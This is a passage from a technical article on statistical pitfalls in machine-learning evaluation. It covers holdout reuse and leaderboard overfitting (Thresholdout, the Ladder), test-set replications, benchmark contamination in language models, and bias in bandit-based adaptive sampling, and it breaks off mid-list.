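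Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, extended the problem to any number of steps. Write $f_t$ for the $t$-th classifier (a model that assigns each item to a class) and $R_t$ for its reported score. An adaptive analyst chooses

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \dots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the analyst's method. The earlier scores depend on which items happen to be in the test set, so $f_t$ depends on them too. With different items, the analyst would have arrived at a different classifier.

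This breaks the usual guarantee. Suppose someone fixes $k$ classifiers before seeing any of $n$ test items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one classifier's test score misses its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up over all of them gives

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 500 classifiers and 10,000 items, all 500 scores lie within 2.2 percentage points of their true values with 95% probability. For $k$ classifiers and $n$ items, the error grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, the same slow rate as when picking the best of several prompts.

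For an adaptive analyst, the sum has to include every classifier the analyst could have ended up with. If the analyst uses one bit of each answer, such as whether a score was above or below half, there are $2^k$ possible sequences of $k$ answers, and each could lead to a different final classifier. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the bound turns $\ln k$ into $k \ln 2$, so the bound on the error grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. After 500 answers about a test set of 10,000 items, the bound is 13.2 points.

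### A good score from random answers

This upper bound is close to what an analyst can actually achieve. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that involves no learning. The version here is slightly stronger than theirs.

On a test set of 10,000 items with two possible answers each, an attacker submits 500 lists of random answers. Their scores differ from 50% by 0.4 points on average. The attacker then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that all 500 score slightly above it. The final submission gives the majority answer of the 500 lists on each item.

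If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a list's average on the test items after the reversals is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.008. On any one item, the sum over 500 lists has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. The majority vote is right when this sum is positive, so its expected score is $\Phi(4.0/22.4)$, or 57.1%. Its true accuracy on new items is still 50%.

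In general the overstatement is about

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} .$$

The standard error of a score on 10,000 items is 0.5 points, so the attacker's result is about 14 standard errors too high. The overstatement is $(2/\pi)\sqrt{k}$ standard errors, whatever the size of the test set. The best single list out of 500 would score only about 51.5%. Combining the lists scores much higher because it uses all 500 scores.

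Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which lowers the expected result to about 55%. A more selective attacker can do better than 57%. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 attributes that had no relation to a two-class label, 10,000 training items, and 10,000 holdout items (items meant to be kept out of all tuning). The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in each, then classified items by a vote of up to 500 of them. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. It exceeded 57% because the threshold raises the average holdout correlation of the voting attributes from 0.8 to 1.5 standard errors. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, since the analyst would still have used the same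 data to choose the attributes and to check the result.

### Limiting the feedback

Both papers also proposed remedies that restrict what an analyst can learn from each score. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training set freely but consult the holdout only through an algorithm. Whoever runs the algorithm sets a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The algorithm draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak.

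1. Add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold.
2. For each classifier the analyst asks about, compute its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the working threshold. If the two accuracies differ by no more than the result, return the training accuracy.
4. Otherwise return the holdout accuracy plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold.
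5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If a classifier does as well on the holdout as on the training set, the analyst learns only that from Thresholdout. The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private, which means that changing any one holdout item hardly changes the probability of any sequence of answers. A classifier built from these answers therefore cannot depend much on the peculiarities of individual holdout items. This allows Thresholdout to answer exponentially many queries in $n$, as long as fewer than about $n^2$ of them are overfitted.

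In the simulation with useless attributes, Thresholdout with $T = 0.04$ kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. When 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues chose less cautious settings than their proof requires. To guarantee answers within 5 points for 500 queries with 95% probability, their formula requires about 6.5 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Language model benchmarks often have no matching training set, but the theorem also holds if another estimate, such as accuracy on a public half of the items, replaces accuracy on the training set.

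Blum and Hardt addressed an easier problem, since the leaderboard of a machine learning competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has a step size $\eta$, for example one point. In terms of accuracy, it works as follows.

1. Score each new submission on the test set.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
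3. Otherwise publish the old best again.

Someone who submits random lists will mostly see the same score repeated, with no hint about which lists to reverse. As before, the proof counts possible histories. The published score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a short record of when it rose, and to what, is enough to reconstruct everything the participant saw. The error is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, even for classifiers fixed in advance. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, since the error bound is about 16 points with 10,000 items, 500 submissions and the most favourable step size. But the bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching only 17 points at 5,000.

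A second version of the Ladder needs no step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one paired standard error, which is roughly a one-sided test at the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because the submissions depend on earlier scores and nothing corrects for the number of tests. They used this version to rerun a photo-quality competition from the contest platform Kaggle. Across 1,785 submissions the rankings barely changed, but the original competition had shown little overfitting.

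The Ladder is easier to defeat if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same concern applies when a company tests many undisclosed variants. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes another attack on the Ladder and an algorithm that resists it better.

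Both 2015 papers discuss a limit on answering adaptive queries, shown by Hardt and Jonathan Ullman and by Thomas Steinke and Ullman. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can stay accurate on more than about $n^2$ adaptive queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution. For 10,000 items, that is about 100 million queries. Inefficient methods can answer exponentially many, so the limit comes from computation rather than a lack of information in the data. The Ladder avoids the limit because it gives no separate estimate for most submissions.

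### Fresh test sets for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, image classification researchers had been reusing the same test sets for almost a decade, a practice the theory warned against. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They studied two benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. For each, they collected new images from the original source, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested published models on the new test set. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

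Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To interpret the drop, let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy over the populations behind them. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}} .$$

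Sampling error is about 1 point at most on the new ImageNet set. One model's scores can't separate the other two terms, but scores from a series of models provide evidence. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If tuning had produced much of their advantage, that advantage should have shrunk on new images. Instead it grew, with each extra point on the old set corresponding to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network fell from 93.5% to 85.2%.

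Distribution shift is the more likely cause. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of candidate photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how often human annotators had agreed that a photograph showed its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most. A minor decision about data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

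A simple model shows how harder images can lower every score without changing the order. Suppose image difficulty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

which falls as $\mu$ rises but always ranks models by skill. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. They also acknowledged a gap in their evidence. If adaptivity had inflated every model's score by the same amount, their comparison could not have detected it. Detecting it would take a second test set from exactly the same distribution.

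Kaggle splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, three had very small test sets, one had data from only seven people, and one had a split that was not properly random.

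A closer analysis found more signs of overfitting. Under a null model without overfitting, p-values for the gap between a submission's public and private scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the largest competitions, too many were small. The excess was greatest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among each team's first submission. Some of the excess may come from similarity between submissions, which the null model ignores. In a contest to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, the top submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part.

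That effect is large relative to sampling error, although Roelofs and colleagues call it small, and it is small for the purpose of choosing a model. The public part had 59,657 items and the private part 139,199, so at an accuracy of 55%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 0.24 points. The overstatement is about four times that. An ordinary confidence interval around the public score would have excluded the same submission's private score. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, but few current language model benchmarks are that large.

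### Why the damage was limited

Before the replications appeared, Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may in effect be running the Ladder already. This happens if they use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore the scores of failed models, which the random-label attack depends on.

Another explanation is that real models resemble each other far more than random lists do. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if the models had erred independently. For models chosen without looking at the scores, the standard calculation allows 257,397 models to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the risk that any score is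 off by more than 1 percentage point exceeds 5%. The paper's bounds, which take similarity into account, roughly quadruple that number.

The benefit is more modest for the winner's curse. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. By the formula for correlated errors in the previous section, the overstatement for the best of several equally good models is then $\sqrt{1-0.6}$, or 63%, of what it would be with independent errors.

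Similarity also helps explain why rankings carry over to new data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined how often a weaker ImageNet model is right where a stronger one is wrong, and found that this was rarer when the difference in accuracy was larger. If the stronger model correctly classifies nearly every image that the weaker one does, a new mix of images is unlikely to reverse their order.

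These studies had to infer the effect of tuning after the fact, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced it deliberately in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, using eight architectures for each. They did 30 runs per architecture, each with a new split of the data. In each run they tried 30 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, then selected the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between these two models' test scores.

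| Benchmark | Average gain from test-tuning | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.12 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 1.1 points | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 1.3 points | 13% |

When there was no gain, the same model was nearly always best on both sets, which explained the result. The eight architectures ranked identically on three of the benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-tuning is relatively benign if everyone does it and reports it openly.

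Fregonara and colleagues also stress that the gain was usually smaller than the variation between runs. But averaging over runs reduces the noise without reducing the gain, so even a small gain can distort a comparison of averages. On MRPC, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.25 points, and the gain is five times as large. When they retested the selected CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage of test-tuning could no longer be distinguished from noise. Random search also exploits a test set only weakly, since no trial uses earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues expect that methods that do use them could produce larger gaps.

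### What changes with language models

Image classifiers learned from a known training set, so a drop in accuracy on new images had only a few possible causes. Developers train language models on much of the internet, which adds two more possible causes.

| Cause of a high score | Typical result on fresh items of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Developers selected models by their test scores | A small drop |
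| The model saw the test items during training | A drop, possibly a very large one |
| The model practised the same type of question | No drop |

Distribution shift complicates all three comparisons, because fresh items may be easier or harder than the old ones for every model.

Training on the test items has by far the largest effect of these. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that two small versions of T5, an older Google model, scored 93.8% and 95.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after being trained on public test data. The best legitimate model on the same leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. Selecting among models that small, trained without the test data, would not produce such scores, however many were compared.

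GSM1k was an early check with fresh items. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned about 1,200 arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school problems. Several model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The comparison could reveal only fairly large effects. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two sets of that size has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a drop of less than about 3 points would usually have gone unnoticed. Most of the overstatements measured by Roelofs and colleagues and by Fregonara and colleagues were smaller than that.

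New test questions of the same type cannot show whether a model was trained on that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this practice training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer data to the training mix or choosing the mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons between models. They studied 56 models of up to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, and compared models from before November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices, with newer ones. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

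They then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. To test whether such training could explain the original lead, they gave it to only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the additional training removed these leads.

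A further experiment makes memorised test items an unlikely explanation. The standard scoring method for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers presented the same items as multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU. Memorising the items should have helped in both formats, whereas practice with multiple-choice questions would help only in the second.

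A lead of this kind can pass any significance test and hold up on new questions of the same type, because the newer models are more accurate on them. But it is a mistake to treat the lead as evidence of greater general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. This requires access to the models' weights.

Another proposal is to stop reusing test items. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators should treat test data as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. It recommends competitions with a steady supply of new tasks, which independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. This prevents most reuse but makes results harder to reproduce.

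Hardt, who co-authored the Ladder paper, Thresholdout and the work on the test task, has since written a book on the subject. Hardt writes in a summary of its argument, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." In Hardt's account, the rankings they produced were reliable. The order of ImageNet models held up even on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size, whereas accuracy figures did not transfer even between similar datasets.

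Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. A worse model can rank ahead of a better one if it was trained more on the test task. Many current leaderboards also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which makes the order sensitive to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change which strong model comes first.

### What a preserved ranking supports

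Even where rankings persist on a new test set, they are weak evidence of which of two closely ranked models is better. The two leading ImageNet models in the replication's main table scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the former leader came third. If the two models disagree on 15% of images, the average for ImageNet models, the old gap of 0.4 points has a paired standard error of 0.17 points and counts as significant. The fitted line predicts a gap of 0.44 points on the new images, but with 10,000 images the standard error is 0.39 points. The tie is therefore compatible with both a real lead and no lead. Detecting a 0.44-point lead with 80% probability would take about 61,000 new images, six times as many as Recht and colleagues collected.

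Rank correlations don't show this, because they mostly reflect the large differences between strong and weak models. Swapping the top two models in a list of eight still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976. In the photo-quality competition, Blum and Hardt took the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard and compared the first with each of the others on the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two of the nine differed significantly from the first.

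Preserving a ranking also depends on all teams searching about equally hard. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, test-tuning raised the scores of all eight architectures by similar amounts, so the differences between them stayed largely the same. Test-tuning by only one team could have changed the ranking. On MRPC, the best architecture with honest tuning was DeBERTa at 86.2%, followed by RoBERTa at 86.0%. With test-tuning, RoBERTa scored 87.1%, which would have put it 0.9 points ahead of an honestly tuned DeBERTa. Test-tuning only the runner-up would also have reversed the top two on MNIST-1D, but not on CIFAR-10, where the leader was further ahead.

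Unequal effort has a similar effect on the 500-item benchmark from the earlier examples. If errors correlate at 0.6 and all prompts are equally good, a developer who reports the best of a hundred prompts will score about 1.2 points higher on average than one who reports the best of ten. Automated agents that rewrite their own code can make many more than a hundred attempts and use each score to decide what to try next.

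## Early results that steer later sampling, 2018 to 2026

An evaluator comparing twenty prompts on a limited budget may not want to give each prompt the same number of runs. Trying every prompt a few times and then giving most of the remaining runs to the ones that are ahead takes fewer runs overall. Each run is one attempt at a new, randomly drawn item, so earlier scores affect only how many runs each prompt gets. Choosing the questions themselves based on earlier answers is a separate problem.

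Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Common algorithms for it include:

- epsilon-greedy, which picks the current leader most of the time and a random option otherwise;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each option from its posterior distribution and picks the option with the highest draw;
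- upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which add to each option's average a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more runs, and pick the highest total.

Researchers usually judge these algorithms by their regret, which is the expected number of successes lost by not always using the best option. Low regret does not guarantee that ordinary confidence intervals will be valid for the resulting data.

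### When the run counts settle

In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei found a condition under which the normal approximation survives adaptive sampling. Researchers now call it stability. Let $N_a$ be the number of runs that option $a$ has received out of $T$ in total. An algorithm is stable if for every option there is a non-random number $n_a^*$, which may depend on $T$, such that

$$\frac{N_a}{n_a^*} \to 1 \ \text{ in probability, and } \ n_a^* \to \infty .$$

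Someone who knew the true success rates could then predict the run counts, to within a small percentage, before the experiment began.

Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why this is enough. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error of run $t$, meaning its score minus the true success rate of the option used. The standardised error of option $a$'s mean is

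$$\sqrt{N_a}\,(\hat\mu_a - \mu_a) = \sqrt{\frac{n_a^*}{N_a}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_a^*}} \sum_{t:\,A_t = a} \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $A_t$ is the option used on run $t$. Whatever happened earlier, the next run's error has mean zero. A version of the central limit theorem covers sums of such errors, provided that their accumulated variance, here $\sigma^2 N_a/n_a^*$, approaches a constant. Stability ensures this and also brings the first factor close to 1. If $N_a/n_a^*$ stays random, the sum can behave like a mixture of distributions with different spreads, which need not be normal.

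Suppose an epsilon-greedy rule sends 90% of runs to whichever of two configurations has the higher observed success rate. If their true success rates are 80% and 60%, the better configuration soon takes a permanent lead, so its share of runs approaches 90% in every repetition of the experiment. If both true rates are 70%, which configuration leads and for how long depends on chance, so the shares differ between repetitions no matter how many runs there are.

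### Why the averages come out low

In a hypothetical comparison, two configurations, A and B, both succeed half the time. The evaluator runs each one 50 times, then gives 90 more runs to whichever is ahead and 10 to the other, tossing a coin if they are tied.

The gap in successes after the first stage has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 coin tosses minus 50. Its average size is

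$$50 \binom{100}{50} 2^{-100} = 3.98 ,$$

so on average the leader is 1.99 successes above the expected 25, and the other is 1.99 below. The later runs are ordinary coin tosses.

| | Leader after 50 runs | Other configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in the first 50 runs | 26.99 | 23.01 |
| Expected successes in the later runs | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Expected final success rate | 51.42% of 140 runs | 46.68% of 60 runs |

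Each configuration leads in half of all repetitions, so each has an expected final mean of 49.05%, a bias of −0.95 percentage points. The first-stage errors are equal and opposite on average, but the leader's 90 extra runs dilute its upward error more than the other configuration's 10 extra runs dilute its downward error.

A general formula gives the same answer. Every run has an expected error of zero at the moment the evaluator assigns it, so the total error of an option's runs, $N_a(\hat\mu_a - \mu_a)$, also averages zero. Rearranging gives

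$$\mathrm{E}[\hat\mu_a] - \mu_a = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N_a, \hat\mu_a)}{\mathrm{E}[N_a]} .$$

In the example, $N_a$ is 140 or 60 with a mean of 100, and its covariance with the final success rate is 40 × (51.42 − 46.68)/2, or about 95. The bias is the negative of this covariance divided by 100, or −0.95 points. Any rule that gives more runs to options with higher averages makes the covariance positive and the bias negative.

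Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the bias is negative for every option under natural conditions on the sampling rule. This surprises many people, because one might expect favouring early leaders to inflate their averages. In 2019, Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo reconciled the result with that expectation by showing that sampling the leader more often biases averages downward, whereas stopping when an option looks good, or reporting the option that came out best, biases them upward. A developer who runs a bandit algorithm and publishes the winner's score introduces both kinds of bias, so the net bias can be positive or negative. In the example, the first-stage leader's final score is 1.42 points too high on average.

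The final mean of configuration A follows a mixture of two distributions. In repetitions where A led after the first stage, its final mean centres on 51.4% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and where it trailed, on 46.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The combined distribution has a longer lower tail. An ordinary 95% interval still contains the true value about 95% of the time here, but its misses depend on the first-stage result. If A trailed, its interval lies wholly below the true value about 5% of the time and almost never above it.

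With fully adaptive algorithms, which update after every run, the bias was long known only by its sign and by rough bounds. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated its leading term for UCB rules whose bonus is $f_T/\sqrt{N_a}$. If $m$ options tie for best and each score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the z-score of a tied option has an expected value of about

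$$-\frac{\sigma}{f_T}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

instead of zero. The standard rule, UCB1, has $f_T = \sqrt{2\ln T}$, which grows so slowly that the bias remains noticeable in very large experiments. For a single best option the formula gives zero, and the true bias is far smaller than the standard error. A clearly worse option has a bias of the order of its standard error squared, so it suffers more from having few runs than from adaptivity.

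Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied options, 1,000 runs and a standard deviation of 0.99. A one-sided 5% test of whether an option falls below its true value gives a false alarm 6.8% of the time, and still does so 6.6% of the time after 10,000 runs. The opposite one-sided test gives correspondingly fewer false alarms, so the leading errors cancel in a two-sided test. Right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which would halve these distortions. However, the testing result applies only to normally distributed scores. A larger bonus reduces the bias but raises regret in proportion to $f_T^2$, because the algorithm spends more runs on options that are clearly behind.

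### Why ties are the hard case

Besides causing bias, adaptive sampling can keep the ordinary z-score from becoming normal, as Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits*. They studied experiments in which the algorithm assigns runs in batches and updates its probabilities between them. As the batches grow, the z-score for the difference between two options becomes normal if one is truly better and the algorithm keeps giving both at least some fixed share of runs, but not if the options are equally good.

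Zhang and colleagues' theorem for Thompson sampling needs only two batches. The first batch is split evenly, on average, between the two options. In the second, the probability that each run uses option 1 equals the posterior probability that option 1 is better, kept between two fixed limits so that both options can still be sampled. If the two options are equally good, the final z-score does not approach a normal distribution as the batches grow. They obtained similar results for epsilon-greedy and UCB rules.

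A short calculation shows where the normal shape is lost. Let $G$ be the z-score of the difference after the first batch, in which each option has $m$ runs, and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the final run counts. Under a tie, the final z-score is

$$Z = \alpha G + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,H, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_2}\right),$$

where $H$ is standard normal and independent of $G$. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much of the early result survives into the final one. In the example with A and B, it is 0.77 whichever configuration leads. With a constant weight, $Z$ is exactly standard normal (treating the success rates themselves as normal), so the test comparing A with B keeps its 5% error rate even though each mean is biased.

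Under Thompson sampling, the first batch's weight in the final z-score depends on the size of the early lead. With two equal batches, the weight is 0.71 if the options are level after the first batch and about 0.80 if one leads by two standard errors. The weight rises because the trailing option then gets few runs that could correct a false lead. Extreme early results therefore persist more than moderate ones, and large z-scores become too frequent. Numerical integration gives a false-positive rate of about 5.5% for a nominal 5% test, if the limits on the sampling probabilities are rarely reached.

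That error is modest, but it comes from a single adaptive step. Zhang and colleagues simulated 25 batches of 100 runs and found visibly non-normal z-scores for all three types of algorithm. In further simulations with batches of 25, the ordinary test exceeded its nominal 5% error rate. Recalibrating the threshold by simulation is difficult because the right threshold depends on the options' unknown success rates and noise. The bootstrap does not solve the problem, because it is valid only if the approximation works equally well for all possible gaps.

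A tie between the options is the worst case. $G$ is then a standard normal variable however large the first batch is, so the split of the second batch always depends on chance. If one option is better, a large enough first batch will almost always lead the algorithm to give that option the maximum share, making $\alpha$ effectively constant. The false-positive rate of an ordinary comparison is defined under the null hypothesis that the options are equal, which is where the test is least reliable.

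Exact ties between real systems are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. For any batch size, some performance gaps are too small for the first batch to detect reliably. When Zhang and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with small but real gaps, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Evaluators need significance tests mostly for such close comparisons.

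### Normal for some options, not for others

Ordinary confidence intervals can be right for some options and wrong for others in the same experiment. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, worked out the limiting behaviour of Thompson sampling for any number of options. The number of runs given to a clearly worse option, or to a single best one, becomes predictable, and that option's z-score approaches a normal distribution. If several options tie for best, their shares of the runs stay random, and their z-scores approach a skewed distribution that depends only on the number of tied options.

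In Han's simulations of these distributions, the middle 95% of z-scores for two tied options run from −2.57 to 1.90, compared with −1.96 to 1.96 for a normal distribution. The median is −0.22. Interpolating between Han's published quantiles gives a miss rate of nearly 10% for an ordinary 95% interval on a tied option, and in about three quarters of those misses the interval lies wholly below the truth. A correct 95% interval would extend from 1.90 standard errors below the mean to 2.57 above it.

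An evaluator does not know how many options are tied, but the limits change little between two and six ties. Deciding whether to treat an option as tied at all is harder. Han's theory covers exact ties and fixed gaps, and a prompt that trails by half a point after a few hundred runs could belong to either group.

The normal approximation may require an impractical number of runs, even for a clearly worse option. Under Thompson sampling, an option that trails the best by $\Delta$ gets about $2\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta^2$ runs out of $T$. For a right-or-wrong score near 50% and a gap of 20 points, this is 115 out of 10,000 runs and 173 out of a million. In *Local Asymptotic Normality for Multi-Armed Bandits*, van den Akker, Werker and Zhou (2025) simulated 500-run experiments with two options, repeating each experiment 50,000 times. With a gap of 0.45 standard deviations, the better option's t-statistic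 was becoming normal, but the worse option's was clearly not, and neither was the t-statistic for the difference. Widening the gap did not help, and at 3.4 standard deviations the worse option usually got a single run. UCB1 gave even less normal results.

Van den Akker and colleagues warn practitioners against relying on the classical theory in experiments where early results steer later sampling, although they proved that it holds in the limit. An evaluator usually wants to know the difference between two options, and the precision of that estimate depends mostly on the option with fewer runs.

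### Sampling rules that keep the counts predictable

One remedy is to choose an algorithm, such as UCB1, whose run counts settle even when options are tied. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, UCB1's bonus after 10,000 runs is 4.3 standard errors of an option's mean, so chance variation in the mean is small compared with the bonus. An option that falls behind in runs gets a larger bonus and soon catches up. Earlier work had shown that UCB rules are stable if the bonus, measured in standard errors, grows faster than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T}$, the rate in the law of the iterated logarithm.

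Praharaj and Khamaru proved that MOSS, a UCB rule with a smaller bonus, and eight related rules are unstable. These rules achieve the best possible growth rate of worst-case regret by shrinking the bonus for options that have already had many runs. Late in the experiment, the bonus is only a constant number of standard errors. If two options are tied, one that gets several low results by chance can then fall below the other and get no further runs, so its low average remains uncorrected. In simulations with two identical options and 10,000 runs, ordinary confidence intervals had substantially less than their nominal coverage under all of these rules.

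Praharaj and Khamaru left open whether any rule of this type could combine stability with the best worst-case regret. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, proved that no algorithm with regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ can satisfy their version of the stability condition. Regret is the same however runs are divided among equally good options, so minimising it does not favour any particular split. Halder and colleagues therefore added a penalty to EXP3 that makes one division of runs uniquely best. EXP3 is a randomised algorithm that updates its sampling probabilities after every run. The modified algorithm is stable, and its regret exceeds the optimal rate by a factor that grows only as a power of $\ln T$.

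Thompson sampling can also be made stable. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, traced its instability to feedback. For two equally good options, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be their current z-scores. The probability that the next run uses option 1 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1 - \sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of runs so far. The z-scores do not shrink as data accumulate, so luck keeps moving this probability away from one half.

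Yan and Zhong's first fix multiplies the variance of the random draws by a factor $s$, which divides the expression inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ grows with the length of the experiment, even slowly, the influence of luck fades and tied options end up with equal shares. The second fix keeps the variance unchanged and adds a UCB-style bonus slightly larger than the usual one. With either fix, the evaluator can use ordinary means and 95% intervals, including intervals for the difference between two options chosen in advance.

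The drawback is extra runs on worse options. Yan and Zhong suggest $s = (1 + \ln\ln T)^2$, which is about 10 for 10,000 runs. Under their limiting formula, each clearly worse option then gets roughly eight times as many runs as it would under ordinary Thompson sampling. In their simulations with six options, three of them tied, this choice brought coverage close to 95%, and regret increased less than the theoretical bounds suggested. Evaluators can usually accept the extra runs, because a failed benchmark run wastes some computation but does not harm a patient or lose a customer.

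### Correcting the analysis afterwards

If an unstable algorithm has already collected the data, the evaluator can change the analysis instead. Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this for data collected in batches.

1. Within each batch, subtract one option's mean from the other's.
2. Divide the difference by its standard error, calculated from that batch's own run counts.
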